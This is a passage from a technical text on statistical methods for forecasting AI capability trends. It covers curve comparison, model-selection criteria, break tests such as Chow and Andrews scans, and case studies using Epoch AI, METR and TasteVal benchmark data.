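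Epoch AI's capability index, as it stood on 1 September 2026, provides a small worked example of the expanding window. The table compares three ways of extending the frontier: a straight line through every record from GPT-4 onwards, a straight line through the records of reasoning models alone, and a quadratic curve through the same reasoning-model records. The errors are root mean squares, in index points, over the four records set in the next six months.

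| Candidate | Fitted to June 2025, error to December 2025 | Fitted to December 2025, error to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all records | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Line for reasoning records | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Quadratic for reasoning records | 5.4 | 3.1 |

In June 2025 there were only five reasoning records. The quadratic bent downwards to fit them, which cut the line's squared error by almost half. But it peaked in August 2025 and predicted a December record of about 147, while the actual record, set by GPT-5.2 Pro, was 155. The line's prediction for December was half a point too high.

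This test is easier for all three candidates than real forecasting would have been. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new data come in, so a forecaster in June 2025 would have had slightly different numbers. The choice to treat reasoning models separately also relies on hindsight.

Expanding-window validation needs a reasonably long series, with enough early points for a first fit of each candidate and enough later points to test it. The tests also overlap, since one AI model with a surprising score in 2026 counts against every earlier window whose forecast includes it. Ten windows therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasts.

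### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough use of this method on AI progress is Epoch AI's study of April 2026, which asked whether capabilities had accelerated. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, estimated from individual questions on several tests, including FrontierMath and mock versions of the AIME, an American school competition
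- an index built in a similar way from results on WeirdML, the set of machine-learning programming tasks

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. In these curves, y is the measure and t is time in years since the first observation. The parameter counts exclude the variance.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, separately for reasoning and other models | 4 |
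| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a break, chosen by BIC | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | a + b · exp(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | 3 |

Epoch AI restricted the parameters of the last five curves, so they can only keep a constant pace or speed up. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at the date t0. The time horizons are expressed as logarithms, so an exponential curve means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

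The first fitting window ended in January 2024 for the time horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose these dates to give each curve at least four or five points. The team then extended the window one observation at a time, and at each step measured the prediction error for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error in advance as the main measure, to balance predicting usefully far ahead with having enough data left to check the predictions.

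Averaging the error over releases gives more weight to months with many releases. For the series of individual releases, Epoch AI therefore also calculated the errors on daily values interpolated between releases.

A small difference in average error might depend on one AI model, so Epoch AI added a stability check. It dropped each observation in turn (or, for the daily series, each continuous 10% block of the data) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 or fewer releases, beating it once is enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

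Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration when compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a jump in level and a faster pace, performed best across those three. In the September update of the capabilities index, the line through 10 record-setting non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, while the line through 13 record-setting reasoning models rose by 14.

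WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions may explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

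The study does not establish the current growth rate, because several other curves that speed up also predicted well on each of the three accelerating measures. A pair of lines implies a constant pace from now on, whereas a quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies a rising one. These curves can differ by less than the noise over six months and then diverge. Even if the line for reasoning models is right, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record set on 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176 points, a range equal to about nine months of progress at the fitted pace.

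Three features of the study's design limit what a forecaster can learn from the winning curve. The most important for S-curves is that none of the eight candidates has a ceiling. The study compared steady progress with acceleration, so it could not test whether a curve that levels off predicts better. Leaving out such curves is reasonable for indices with no built-in maximum, but it means the result is not evidence against an S-curve.

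Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight, since it already knew about reasoning models when it chose the candidates. Validation protects against tuning a curve's parameters to noise, but not against hindsight in that choice. The line for reasoning models has also had only a short test, because nobody could have fitted one before December 2024, when the second record-setting reasoning model on the capabilities index, OpenAI's o1, came out.

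Finally, the three accelerating measures overlap because all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct results). The measures' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months, including more computation per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

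### Simulating from the simpler curve

The 1%, 16% and 29% error rates above are calculated as if a second wave were three ordinary regression terms. But if the wave's height is zero, its midpoint and growth rate have no effect and so no true values, and the standard theory behind the thresholds no longer applies. The search can also try the wave at every date and keep the position that best matches the noise. False alarms are therefore probably more common than these rates.

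Simulation avoids the theory. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Fit one logistic curve and estimate the error variance as S/(n − 3).
2. Generate 1,000 artificial series by adding fresh random errors to that curve on the original dates.
3. Fit both one and two curves to every series, with the same starting points and limits as for the real data.
4. Record how much the second curve cuts the squared error each time.

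If the cut in the real data is larger than in 95% of the artificial series, one curve plus noise is an unlikely explanation. If a fifth of the artificial series have a cut at least as large as the real one, the second wave has little support, regardless of its AIC.

For a frontier series, the artificial data should go through the same selection as the real data. The forecaster simulates scores for all models, including those that set no record, and then takes the running maximum. This reproduces the series' upward bias and correlated errors, which neither AIC nor BIC accounts for.

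It also helps to simulate series from the fitted double logistic and count how often the method detects the second wave. If it does so in only a third of them, failing to find a second wave in the real data is weak evidence that none exists. Similar simulations can test for a break at a given date, though the test is more complicated if the forecaster picked the date after seeing the scores.

### The prior inside BIC

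BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation that gives every candidate model the same probability before anyone sees the data. A common objection is that this assumption isn't neutral. Burnham and Anderson call equal odds "never innocent" because using them means treating one candidate as the truth. They argue that all the candidates are approximations, and that the number of parameters worth estimating depends on how much data there is.

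They show that AIC can also be read as Bayesian, with prior probabilities proportional to exp(½K · ln(n) − K). With 15 points, this gives prior odds of 2.9 to 1 in favour of two logistic curves over one. The same calculation for AICc gives odds of about 140 to 1 against two curves. A forecaster who chooses a criterion therefore also chooses prior odds on the number of curves, even without stating them.

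A Bayesian forecaster instead states explicit odds on the number of curves and gives each parameter a prior distribution, such as a ceiling between 85% and 100%. The forecaster then calculates the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood of the scores averaged over all the parameter values the prior allows. A flexible curve spreads its probability over many possible score histories, so its marginal likelihood is lower unless the flexibility improves the fit enough to compensate.

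The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a single curve, and the BIC of the double curve is 6 points lower. The Bayes factor is then about exp(3), or 20, in favour of the double curve, and the posterior odds are 5 to 1 for it. Someone who started with even odds would end at 20 to 1, and the difference between the two results is due only to their prior odds.

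The drawback is that the priors can determine the answer when there are few data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a Bayesian model to METR's results on individual tasks, up to GPT-5.2, with four shapes for the growth of ability: a line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four scored about equally well at predicting left-out results, but their forecasts were very different. The average date for reaching a time horizon of 125 years was July 2032 with the line and December 2029 with the quadratic, while the S-curve almost never reached even one month.

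The same analysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date after seeing the data was practically the same as the prior, so the data contained little or no information about it. Comparing the estimate with the prior is a useful check on any Bayesian fit, because a parameter whose distribution has hardly moved mostly reflects the forecaster's assumption.

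Korenblit refitted the model with a fifth option, two lines joined at a bend. Stacking, which weights models so that their mixture best predicts left-out data, gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest. The two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit calls the result "a lean, not a clear win". The comparison used thousands of task results, but the shape of the trend depended on a few dozen AI models at most.

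### A decision procedure

These checks have different weaknesses, so a forecaster should run them in order and expect most frontier series to stop at an early step.

1. **List the candidates before fitting.** Include a straight line and a single logistic curve. Add a double logistic only if there is a reason to expect two waves, such as a new training method or a known gap between easy and hard questions. Fix the floor and ceiling wherever evidence about the test allows it.
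2. **Count the real records.** Burnham and Anderson assume that data support roughly one parameter for every 10 to 20 observations. By that standard 15 records support one or two, which is enough for a logistic curve with a known ceiling. With fewer than about 12 records, a free double logistic is hardly worth trying.
3. **Compare AICc, with the variance counted.** Treat a difference of less than 2 as a tie and keep the simpler curve. If AICc and BIC disagree, or the ranking depends on whether K includes the variance, regard the number of curves as undecided. Discard any winner that is impossible in the long run, such as a line that passes 100%, as a forecast beyond the next few releases.
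4. **Predict later scores.** If at least four or five records remain after the first fitting window, use an expanding window, with the forecast distance chosen in advance. Drop each record in turn to see whether the winner changes.
5. **Simulate from the simpler curve.** Accept the second wave only if noise around a single curve rarely produces such a large improvement.
6. **Look outside the series.** Check whether the second wave also shows up on other benchmarks and in separate scores for easy and hard questions.
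7. **Keep every curve that survives.** If two or more remain, report a forecast from each, or average them with weights based on AICc or on stated prior odds. Where their forecasts differ widely, the range is more informative than the average.

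## Testing for a break in the trend

Fitting a second logistic curve takes a lot of data. A forecaster who only wants to know whether progress changed around a certain date can use a break test, which compares one trend line for the whole series with separate lines before and after that date.

### Why the scale matters

A break test that fits straight lines makes sense only on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. That scale can be a capability index, the logarithm of the time horizon if steady progress means a constant doubling time, or the log-odds of a benchmark score if the ceiling is known. Percentage scores are unsuitable because they follow a curve even when progress is steady.

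Fitting straight lines to raw scores can show a break where there is none. Suppose a benchmark's record scores at half-year intervals are 1.5%, 4.1%, 10.9%, 25.9%, 50.0% and 74.1%. They lie on a single logistic curve, and the underlying pace of progress never changes. But one straight line through the first three scores and another through the last three fit far better than one straight line through all six. The usual test statistic, F, is about 130, and any value above 19 would normally count as evidence of a break. The log-odds of the scores rise by about 1.05 at each interval, so there is no break on that scale.

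### Jumps and changes of pace

Capability can jump to a new level, change its pace, or do both at once. One equation covers all three cases:

C(t) = a + b · t + J · D(t) + s · (t − T) · D(t)

Here T is the date of the break, and D(t) is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. J is the size of the jump and s is the change in pace.

Suppose capability has been rising by 7 points a year. A one-time jump of 7 points puts it a year ahead of the old trend, and the lead stays at 7 points. If the pace doubles instead, the lead is 3.5 points after six months and 14 points after two years, and it keeps growing. A jump is therefore easier to detect soon after it happens, while a change of pace matters more for long-range forecasts.

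Fitting separate lines to the two periods allows for both a jump in scores and a change in slope. A forecaster who expects only a change in slope can make the lines meet at the break date T, which removes one parameter. But joined lines can fit a jump only by changing slope, so a one-off gain may look like lasting acceleration.

### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. It measures how much the separate lines reduce the squared error:

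F = [(S1 − S2) / k] / [S2 / (n − m)]

S1 is the sum of squared residuals around a single line, and S2 is the sum around the two separate lines. There are n records, k parameters that may change at the break, and m parameters in the two lines together. For straight lines, k is 2 and m is 4.

Suppose 12 record-setting models, released six months apart, score 102, 103, 111, 114, 122, 123, 134, 138, 147, 151, 162 and 165 on a capability index. Before seeing the scores, a forecaster decided to test for a break between the sixth and seventh releases.

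| Fit | Pace, in points a year | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|
| One line through all 12 records | 12.1 | 69.7 |
| Line through records 1 to 6 | 9.4 | 16.6 |
| Line through records 7 to 12 | 13.2 | 15.2 |

The two separate lines have a combined S2 of 31.8, so F = (37.9/2) / (31.8/8), or about 4.8. If there were no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 4.46 5% of the time, so the result is just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043).

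The ordinary Chow threshold applies only if the data played no part in choosing the break date. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believe it changed the path of economic output because a slowdown followed. They therefore chose 1974 by looking at the data, even if only informally, so the threshold no longer applies. A forecaster can use the date of a famous event only if they can argue that they selected it for reasons unrelated to the series.

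### A date chosen from the data

Suppose the forecaster had no date in mind and tried every split that leaves at least three records on each side:

| Split after record | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The largest F is still 4.8, but it is now weaker evidence because a large value is more likely to arise by chance across seven tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold by chance about 30% of the time. The tests share data, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

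The remedy is to compare the largest F with the values it usually takes when there is no break. These values do not come from standard theory, because a series without a break has no true break date to estimate. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected thresholds for a test published ten years earlier. For two parameters in a large sample, the 5% threshold rises from 3.0 for a fixed date to 5.9 for a scan that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. Leaving out 25% at each end, as in the example, lowers the threshold to 5.4. The example's F of 4.8 is below that, so the scan does not find a significant break.

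Even these thresholds are too lenient for most benchmark histories. They assume a large sample and explanatory variables that have no trend, but in a trend line the explanatory variable is time itself. The lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) give an example with about 200 quarterly figures for US economic output. The published thresholds gave a p-value of 0.8% for the largest test statistic, while a simulation based on the data gave 10.6%.

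Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, used simulation to set thresholds for detecting a break in the trend of US output after the Second World War. He fitted a model with no break, generated 1,000 artificial series by resampling its errors, and scanned each series for the break date with the largest F statistic. The ordinary 5% threshold for F was 3.1, but the simulated 5% threshold for the largest F was 10.2. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, which the artificial series matched or exceeded a little over 40% of the time. The same method can be used for benchmark scores, but the thresholds must be simulated again because these ones reflect how strongly output depends on its own recent values.

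Assuming that the forecaster searched every date for the largest F guards against false alarms, but Christiano also acknowledges that it makes real breaks harder to detect. If the forecaster really considered only a few years, a lower threshold would be fair. Christiano tried six rules for choosing the date and found that the correct threshold depended heavily on the rule. People rarely choose a date by a rule they can write down, so the threshold for a full search is safer when the date was picked by eye.

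Other tests combine the statistics for all dates instead of using only the largest. The Stata manual page for *estat sbsingle* reports that tests based on averages detect breaks much more often than tests based on the maximum. But the tests can disagree, as in the manual's example on US interest rates, where the p-value is 4.4% for the maximum and 14.7% for the average. Running several tests and reporting the most favourable is another way of searching for significance, so the forecaster should choose one test beforehand.

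A long series may have several breaks. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) presents an efficient method for finding the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. A simpler approach is to find one break, split the series there and test each part again. The software company Estima points out that Bai and Perron's method can't handle trends whose slope changes without a jump. For frontier series, the bigger obstacle is the small number of records. Two breaks divide 15 records into three groups of about five, and a line fitted to five points is very uncertain.

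### The TasteVal analysis

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a good example of a break scan on AI data. It tests how well AI models design and interpret machine-learning experiments. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time human experts need to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same score as the experts in half the computing time.

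Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models and fitted trends to the 17 they counted as frontier models at release. A single line through the logarithm of the multiplier fitted poorly, because the models in the middle of the period were below it and those at both ends were above it. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest F-statistic was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025.

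The F of 26.5 was judged against 3,000 artificial series, each made by resampling the residuals from the single line and put through the same full scan. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large. The separate lines imply that the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

The 95% interval for the later doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it from 1,000 further samples, redrawing the tasks and the models' attempts and choosing the break date again for each one. Keeping the date fixed would have narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months by ignoring the uncertainty about when the change happened.

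They ran the same scan on a second measure, the quality of a model's final result regardless of computing time. The largest F was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2. If they had fixed that date in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.8%. An F of 7.2 also exceeds Andrews's 5% threshold for a scan, so using that published threshold would have led them to conclude that the trend broke. But an F this large appeared in 12% of their resampled series, so they kept a single trend.

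The break in the compute multiplier survived several checks. It also appears at GPT-5.2 when the forecaster plots the multiplier against Epoch AI's capability index instead of the date, so faster general progress does not fully explain it. TasteVal compares models from different periods with different reference performances, which might have created the break. But the break usually remained when the team compared every model directly with the human experts. The evidence weakened most when the team left out the two newest models, but 82% of the samples still showed a break.

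The evidence for a change in the trend is therefore strong, but weaker for a sudden change in December 2025. Only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, and the interval for the earlier doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months. Two lines would also fit a gradually accelerating trend better than one. Hansen similarly warned in 1992 that an unstable trend often means the model has the wrong form or leaves out an important variable.

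### Placebo dates

A placebo date is one on which nothing relevant happened. If a test finds equally strong breaks at several placebo dates, its result at the proposed date is weak evidence of a break there. The comparison also helps reveal curvature or correlated errors that inflate the F statistic throughout the series.

In the 12-record example, the proposed date has the highest F of the seven possible splits. If each split were equally likely to have the highest F by chance, the proposed date would rank first one time in seven, or 14% of the time. This kind of ranking cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than 20 possible splits, so most frontier series are too short for it.

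Dates close to a real break also make poor placebos, because splitting the series there still separates most of the records before the break from most of those after it. That may be why the split after the fifth record has an F of 4.1. It is better to use placebo dates from a period that ends before the proposed break, if that period has enough records, or to test the proposed date on benchmarks that the event should not have affected.

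Andrews devised a related test for a break near the end of a series, which a scan would usually miss. It compares the instability of the latest few observations with that of every earlier run of the same length. In Hansen's lecture, the last three years of US output data gave a p-value of 20% for forecasts one quarter ahead, so the test gave no strong evidence of a break.

### How precisely data can date a break

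The date of a statistically significant break can still be very uncertain. Jushan Bai derived a standard confidence interval for the date, whose width is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the size of the change. If the change is half as large, the interval is four times as wide.

Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argue that Bai's intervals are too narrow unless the break is large, and their own can be much wider. For example, Hansen's best estimate of when US economic growth became steadier is the second half of 1983. Bai's 90% interval covers only three quarters of that year, while Elliott and Müller's runs from late 1980 to late 1993. Hansen recommends calculating both, although he is unsure whether the wider intervals are too wide.

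Resampling shows the uncertainty more directly. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier's break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4 in 20%, with most of the rest at other nearby releases.

The release schedule also limits how precisely a break can be dated. When the forecaster fits separate lines to the two periods, F depends only on which records fall on each side of the break. In the 12-record example, every date in the half-year between the sixth and seventh records gives the same two lines and the same F of 4.8. More precise scores would not show which of those dates is right.

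The size of the jump depends on which date within the gap is used. Extending the two lines to the date of the sixth record gives a jump of 2.1 points. Extending them to the date of the seventh record gives 4.0 points, because the lines are moving apart. The same evidence is therefore consistent with capability jumps of different sizes at different dates.

The frontier series of Epoch AI's index has a long gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a test on it cannot distinguish a break in April 2023 from one in December 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn date a break to 11 December 2025, but it could likewise have come at any time between GPT-5.2 and a neighbouring release. A forecaster can narrow a gap by adding models that did not set records, or another benchmark with records set during the gap.

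If the lines have to meet at the break, the choice of break date within the gap does affect the fit, because moving the meeting point changes both lines. In the example, the sum of squared residuals is 35.0 if the lines meet at the sixth record and 43.3 if they meet at the seventh. With a noise variance of about 4, this difference is too small to rule out either date. The comparison also assumes that there was no jump at the break.

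### Power and false alarms

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change that really happened. Suppose that six records at half-year intervals show capability rising by 7 points a year, and that the pace increases just after the sixth. If random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a Chow test at the correct date has the following power:

| New pace | Three records after the change | Six records after the change |
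|---|---|---|
| 10.5 points a year | 17% | 48% |
| 14 points a year | 54% | 97% |

Even if the pace doubles, a test with a year and a half of records after the break has only slightly better than a 50% chance of detecting the change. A scan over possible break dates has less power because its threshold is higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a much faster method. The team simulated AI models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old pace. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The team estimated capability from the simulated scores, then fitted two lines to the capability frontier, estimating the break date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a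 chosen factor.

When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, this method detected a doubling of pace two to three months after it began. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, with an eightfold increase in pace taking about as long to detect as a doubling.

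The method is fast partly because it is lenient. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, if a real acceleration had a one-in-five chance of happening in some period and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. The team recommends using it to flag possible accelerations to investigate further. On the actual capability data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of 2 that the team required.

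Comparing slopes while ignoring their uncertainty makes false alarms likely, because a line through a few recent records can be steep by chance. Scanning for a break with a threshold set by resampling controls the false-alarm rate, but it needs more records to detect the same change.

With few records, not finding a significant break is only weak evidence that progress was steady. The scan of the 12-record example was not significant at the 5% level, but if we treat the break date as fixed, the 95% interval for the increase in pace runs from 0.7 to 6.9 points a year. The true uncertainty is greater because the forecaster chose the date from the data. Reporting such an interval is more useful than reporting "no break" because it shows how large a change the test could have missed.

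### A break or a second logistic curve

On the log-odds scale, a change of slope means that the growth rate k of a logistic curve has changed while its ceiling has stayed the same. Adding a second, well-separated logistic curve changes the slope twice. The log-odds rise more slowly as the first curve nears its own limit, then faster again as the second curve begins to climb. A test for one break describes this pattern badly.

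In the double-logistic example, where a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the log-odds of the total score rise by 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.8 in successive years. A forecaster might report a slowdown followed by an acceleration, although capability rose steadily.

Scanning for a break raises the same statistical problem as testing for a second wave. In both cases, the forecaster can find a suitable threshold by simulating data from the simpler model.

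Soon after a change, a broken line and a double logistic may fit a capability index about equally well, but the broken line forecasts a rise at the new pace indefinitely, while the double logistic forecasts an eventual leveling off. A significant break is evidence that the old trend has ended, but it does not show whether the new one has a ceiling.

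## Was the release of ChatGPT a break?

One way to test the claim that ChatGPT changed the trend is to check whether the best AI scores jumped, or started to rise faster, within about a year of its release on 30 November 2022. The scores should be on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but without some limit any later change would count as support for the claim.

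There is little reason to expect a jump on the day of the release. ChatGPT was a product launch, and Epoch AI and METR both date GPT-3.5, the model series behind it, to March 2022. If the launch changed the trend, it probably did so through what companies did next, such as spending more or releasing models sooner.

The choice of date also depends partly on the data. People remember ChatGPT partly because AI seemed to speed up afterwards, so Hansen's warning about the 1974 oil shock applies here too. A result that only just passes the ordinary Chow threshold is therefore weak evidence of a break.

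### METR's time horizons

METR's series goes back furthest. These are its first seven record-holders, with the dates that Ge and colleagues list and the time horizons from METR's original set of tasks:

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | up to 8 seconds |
| davinci-002 (for GPT-3) | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4–15 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 14–59 seconds |
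| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5–9.7 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 4–16 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 4–18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | 9–34 minutes |

Only three models in the series predate ChatGPT, and none falls between 15 March 2022 and 14 March 2023. Separate lines before and after a break fit equally well wherever in that year the forecaster places the break. The forecaster therefore cannot use the series to distinguish an effect of ChatGPT from an effect of GPT-4's arrival, or of anything else that happened in those twelve months.

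It does show a large gain across the gap. The horizon grew ninefold in a year, and GPT-4 scored 3.5 times as high as a line through the three earlier models would predict. This is the best evidence for a break near ChatGPT in any set of scores, but it is weak.

Three points are too few to predict a fourth with much precision. The line predicts a horizon of 1.5 minutes for GPT-4, with a 95% prediction interval from about 3 seconds to 42 minutes. GPT-4's actual horizon of 5.4 minutes is well inside that interval.

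The tasks also change at the same point. Kwa and colleagues wrote a set of tasks of 30 seconds or less to measure models from before 2023. The three early horizons depend mostly on these tasks, while the later ones depend mostly on tasks of a minute or more. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between the two sets, which could shift GPT-4's horizon relative to those of earlier models.

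METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks but kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because retesting them would have required major changes to the software that runs them. This added a second join in the same gap, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The revision cut GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35%, to 3.5 minutes, so the gain across the gap in the combined series is sixfold instead of ninefold.

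Progress after the gap was slow. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon's doubling time was about 18 months, compared with nine or ten months for the three models before ChatGPT. In METR's revised figures, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. One unusually strong release or a measurement error in GPT-4's favour would produce this pattern, but a lasting increase in pace from late 2022 would not.

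A Chow test on the gap gives a misleadingly positive result. For the 15 record-holders from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the F statistic is about 5.4, and the 5% threshold for a date fixed in advance is 4.0. But most other dates pass as well:

| Series split after | F |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.3 |
| GPT-4, November version (2023) | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 6.6 |
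| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.7 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (October 2024) | 5.4 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.9 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1.6 |

The gap that contains ChatGPT's release ranks fifth of the ten. The horizons rose faster in the later years, so almost any split fits better than a single line. The highest value, for a split just after GPT-4o, is only slightly above 5.9, Andrews's large-sample threshold for a scan, and that threshold is too lenient for a series this short.

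Comparing successive versions of GPT gives a similarly unclear answer. Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Given the release dates, those gains imply doubling times of 6.5 and 6.2 months, so the pace hardly changed. With METR's revised values for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the doubling times become 7.4 and 4.9 months. The revision alone turns a steady trend into an acceleration because both doubling times depend heavily on the value for GPT-4.

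### Epoch AI's early scores

Epoch AI's capability index normally starts in 2023, but for its study of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI relaxed the data requirements and extended the index back to December 2021. It stopped there because only two usable models remained from 2019 and 2020. The main early scores are:

| Model | Release date | Score | Interval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | 82–110 | yes |
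| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | 89–116 | yes |
| InstructGPT | 27 January 2022 | 104.6 | 80–112 | no |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | 94–127 | yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 | yes |
| Chinchilla | 29 March 2022 | 111.0 | 90–116 | no |
| PaLM | 4 April 2022 | 114.6 | 99–119 | no |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 | yes |

The record-holders have the same one-year gap as METR's. Including models that did not set records would not fill it, because the table has no model released between 11 May 2022 and 24 February 2023.

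All four records before ChatGPT fall within 97 days. A line through them rises by 45 points a year and, if extended, reaches about 163 by the release of GPT-4. That is about the same as the highest score on the September 2026 version of the index, 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 set in June 2026.

A Chow test that uses this line gives an F of about 3.8, right at the 5% threshold, but this is not credible evidence that progress slowed around the time of ChatGPT. The fitted slope falls from 45 points a year to 13, but the early slope mostly reflects the order in which a few laboratories announced their models that winter. Leaving out GPT-3.5 alone cuts the early slope to 21 points a year.

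The uncertainty in each early score makes the problem worse. The interval for Gopher's score is 27 points wide, while those for leading models from 2025 are often about 5. GPT-4 scored 7 points more than GPT-3.5, but if their errors are independent, the true difference could range from a fall of about 5 points to a gain of about 23.

Forcing the two lines to meet at the break makes the early slope more reasonable, because the later records then help to determine it. Epoch AI used this method on its 17 records. The table compares several break dates with the same data:

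| Date of break | Pace before | Pace after | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
| 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 6.8 | 12.2 | 221 |
| 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) | 7.7 | 12.4 | 216 |
| 8 April 2024 (best fit) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| 12 September 2024 (first reasoning models) | 9.1 | 16.8 | 159 |

A break at ChatGPT's release reduces the squared error by only 7%, which could easily be due to noise, while a break in April 2024 reduces it by 42%. The two fits have the same number of parameters, and the April 2024 fit has an AIC 8 points lower. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 rows are almost the same, so joined lines cannot distinguish those two events any better than separate lines can.

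The scores around the gap also show no sign of a faster pace. The record rose by 7 points in the year that includes ChatGPT's release and by less than 1 point in the next eleven and a half months. Epoch AI's fitted pace for the whole period before April 2024 is 8 points a year. As with the time horizons, GPT-4's score may be too high, which would make the first gain look too large and the second too small. The average over the two years is about 4 points a year and does not depend on GPT-4's score.

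### Where researchers find breaks

Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates and found that a break on 8 April 2024 fit best. At that date the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI summarizes as an increase of about 90%. The fit with a break had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for a single line, and it had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 resamples of the data.

That evidence is weaker than it looks because there are only 17 records. Applying the small-sample correction and counting the error variance as a parameter shrinks the advantage from 5.2 points to 1.6, which is close to a tie. Epoch AI also did not compare the two lines with a curve that speeds up smoothly.

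The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It starts three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, so it excludes the release date but does not rule out a change within a year of the launch.

For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a similar break in October 2024, with growth becoming 40% faster. Epoch AI's table of METR results dates GPT-3.5 to September 2023, when OpenAI released the substitute that METR tested. With that date, GPT-3.5 set no record, because GPT-4 was already far ahead. The only record-setting models from before ChatGPT would then be GPT-2 and GPT-3, with almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

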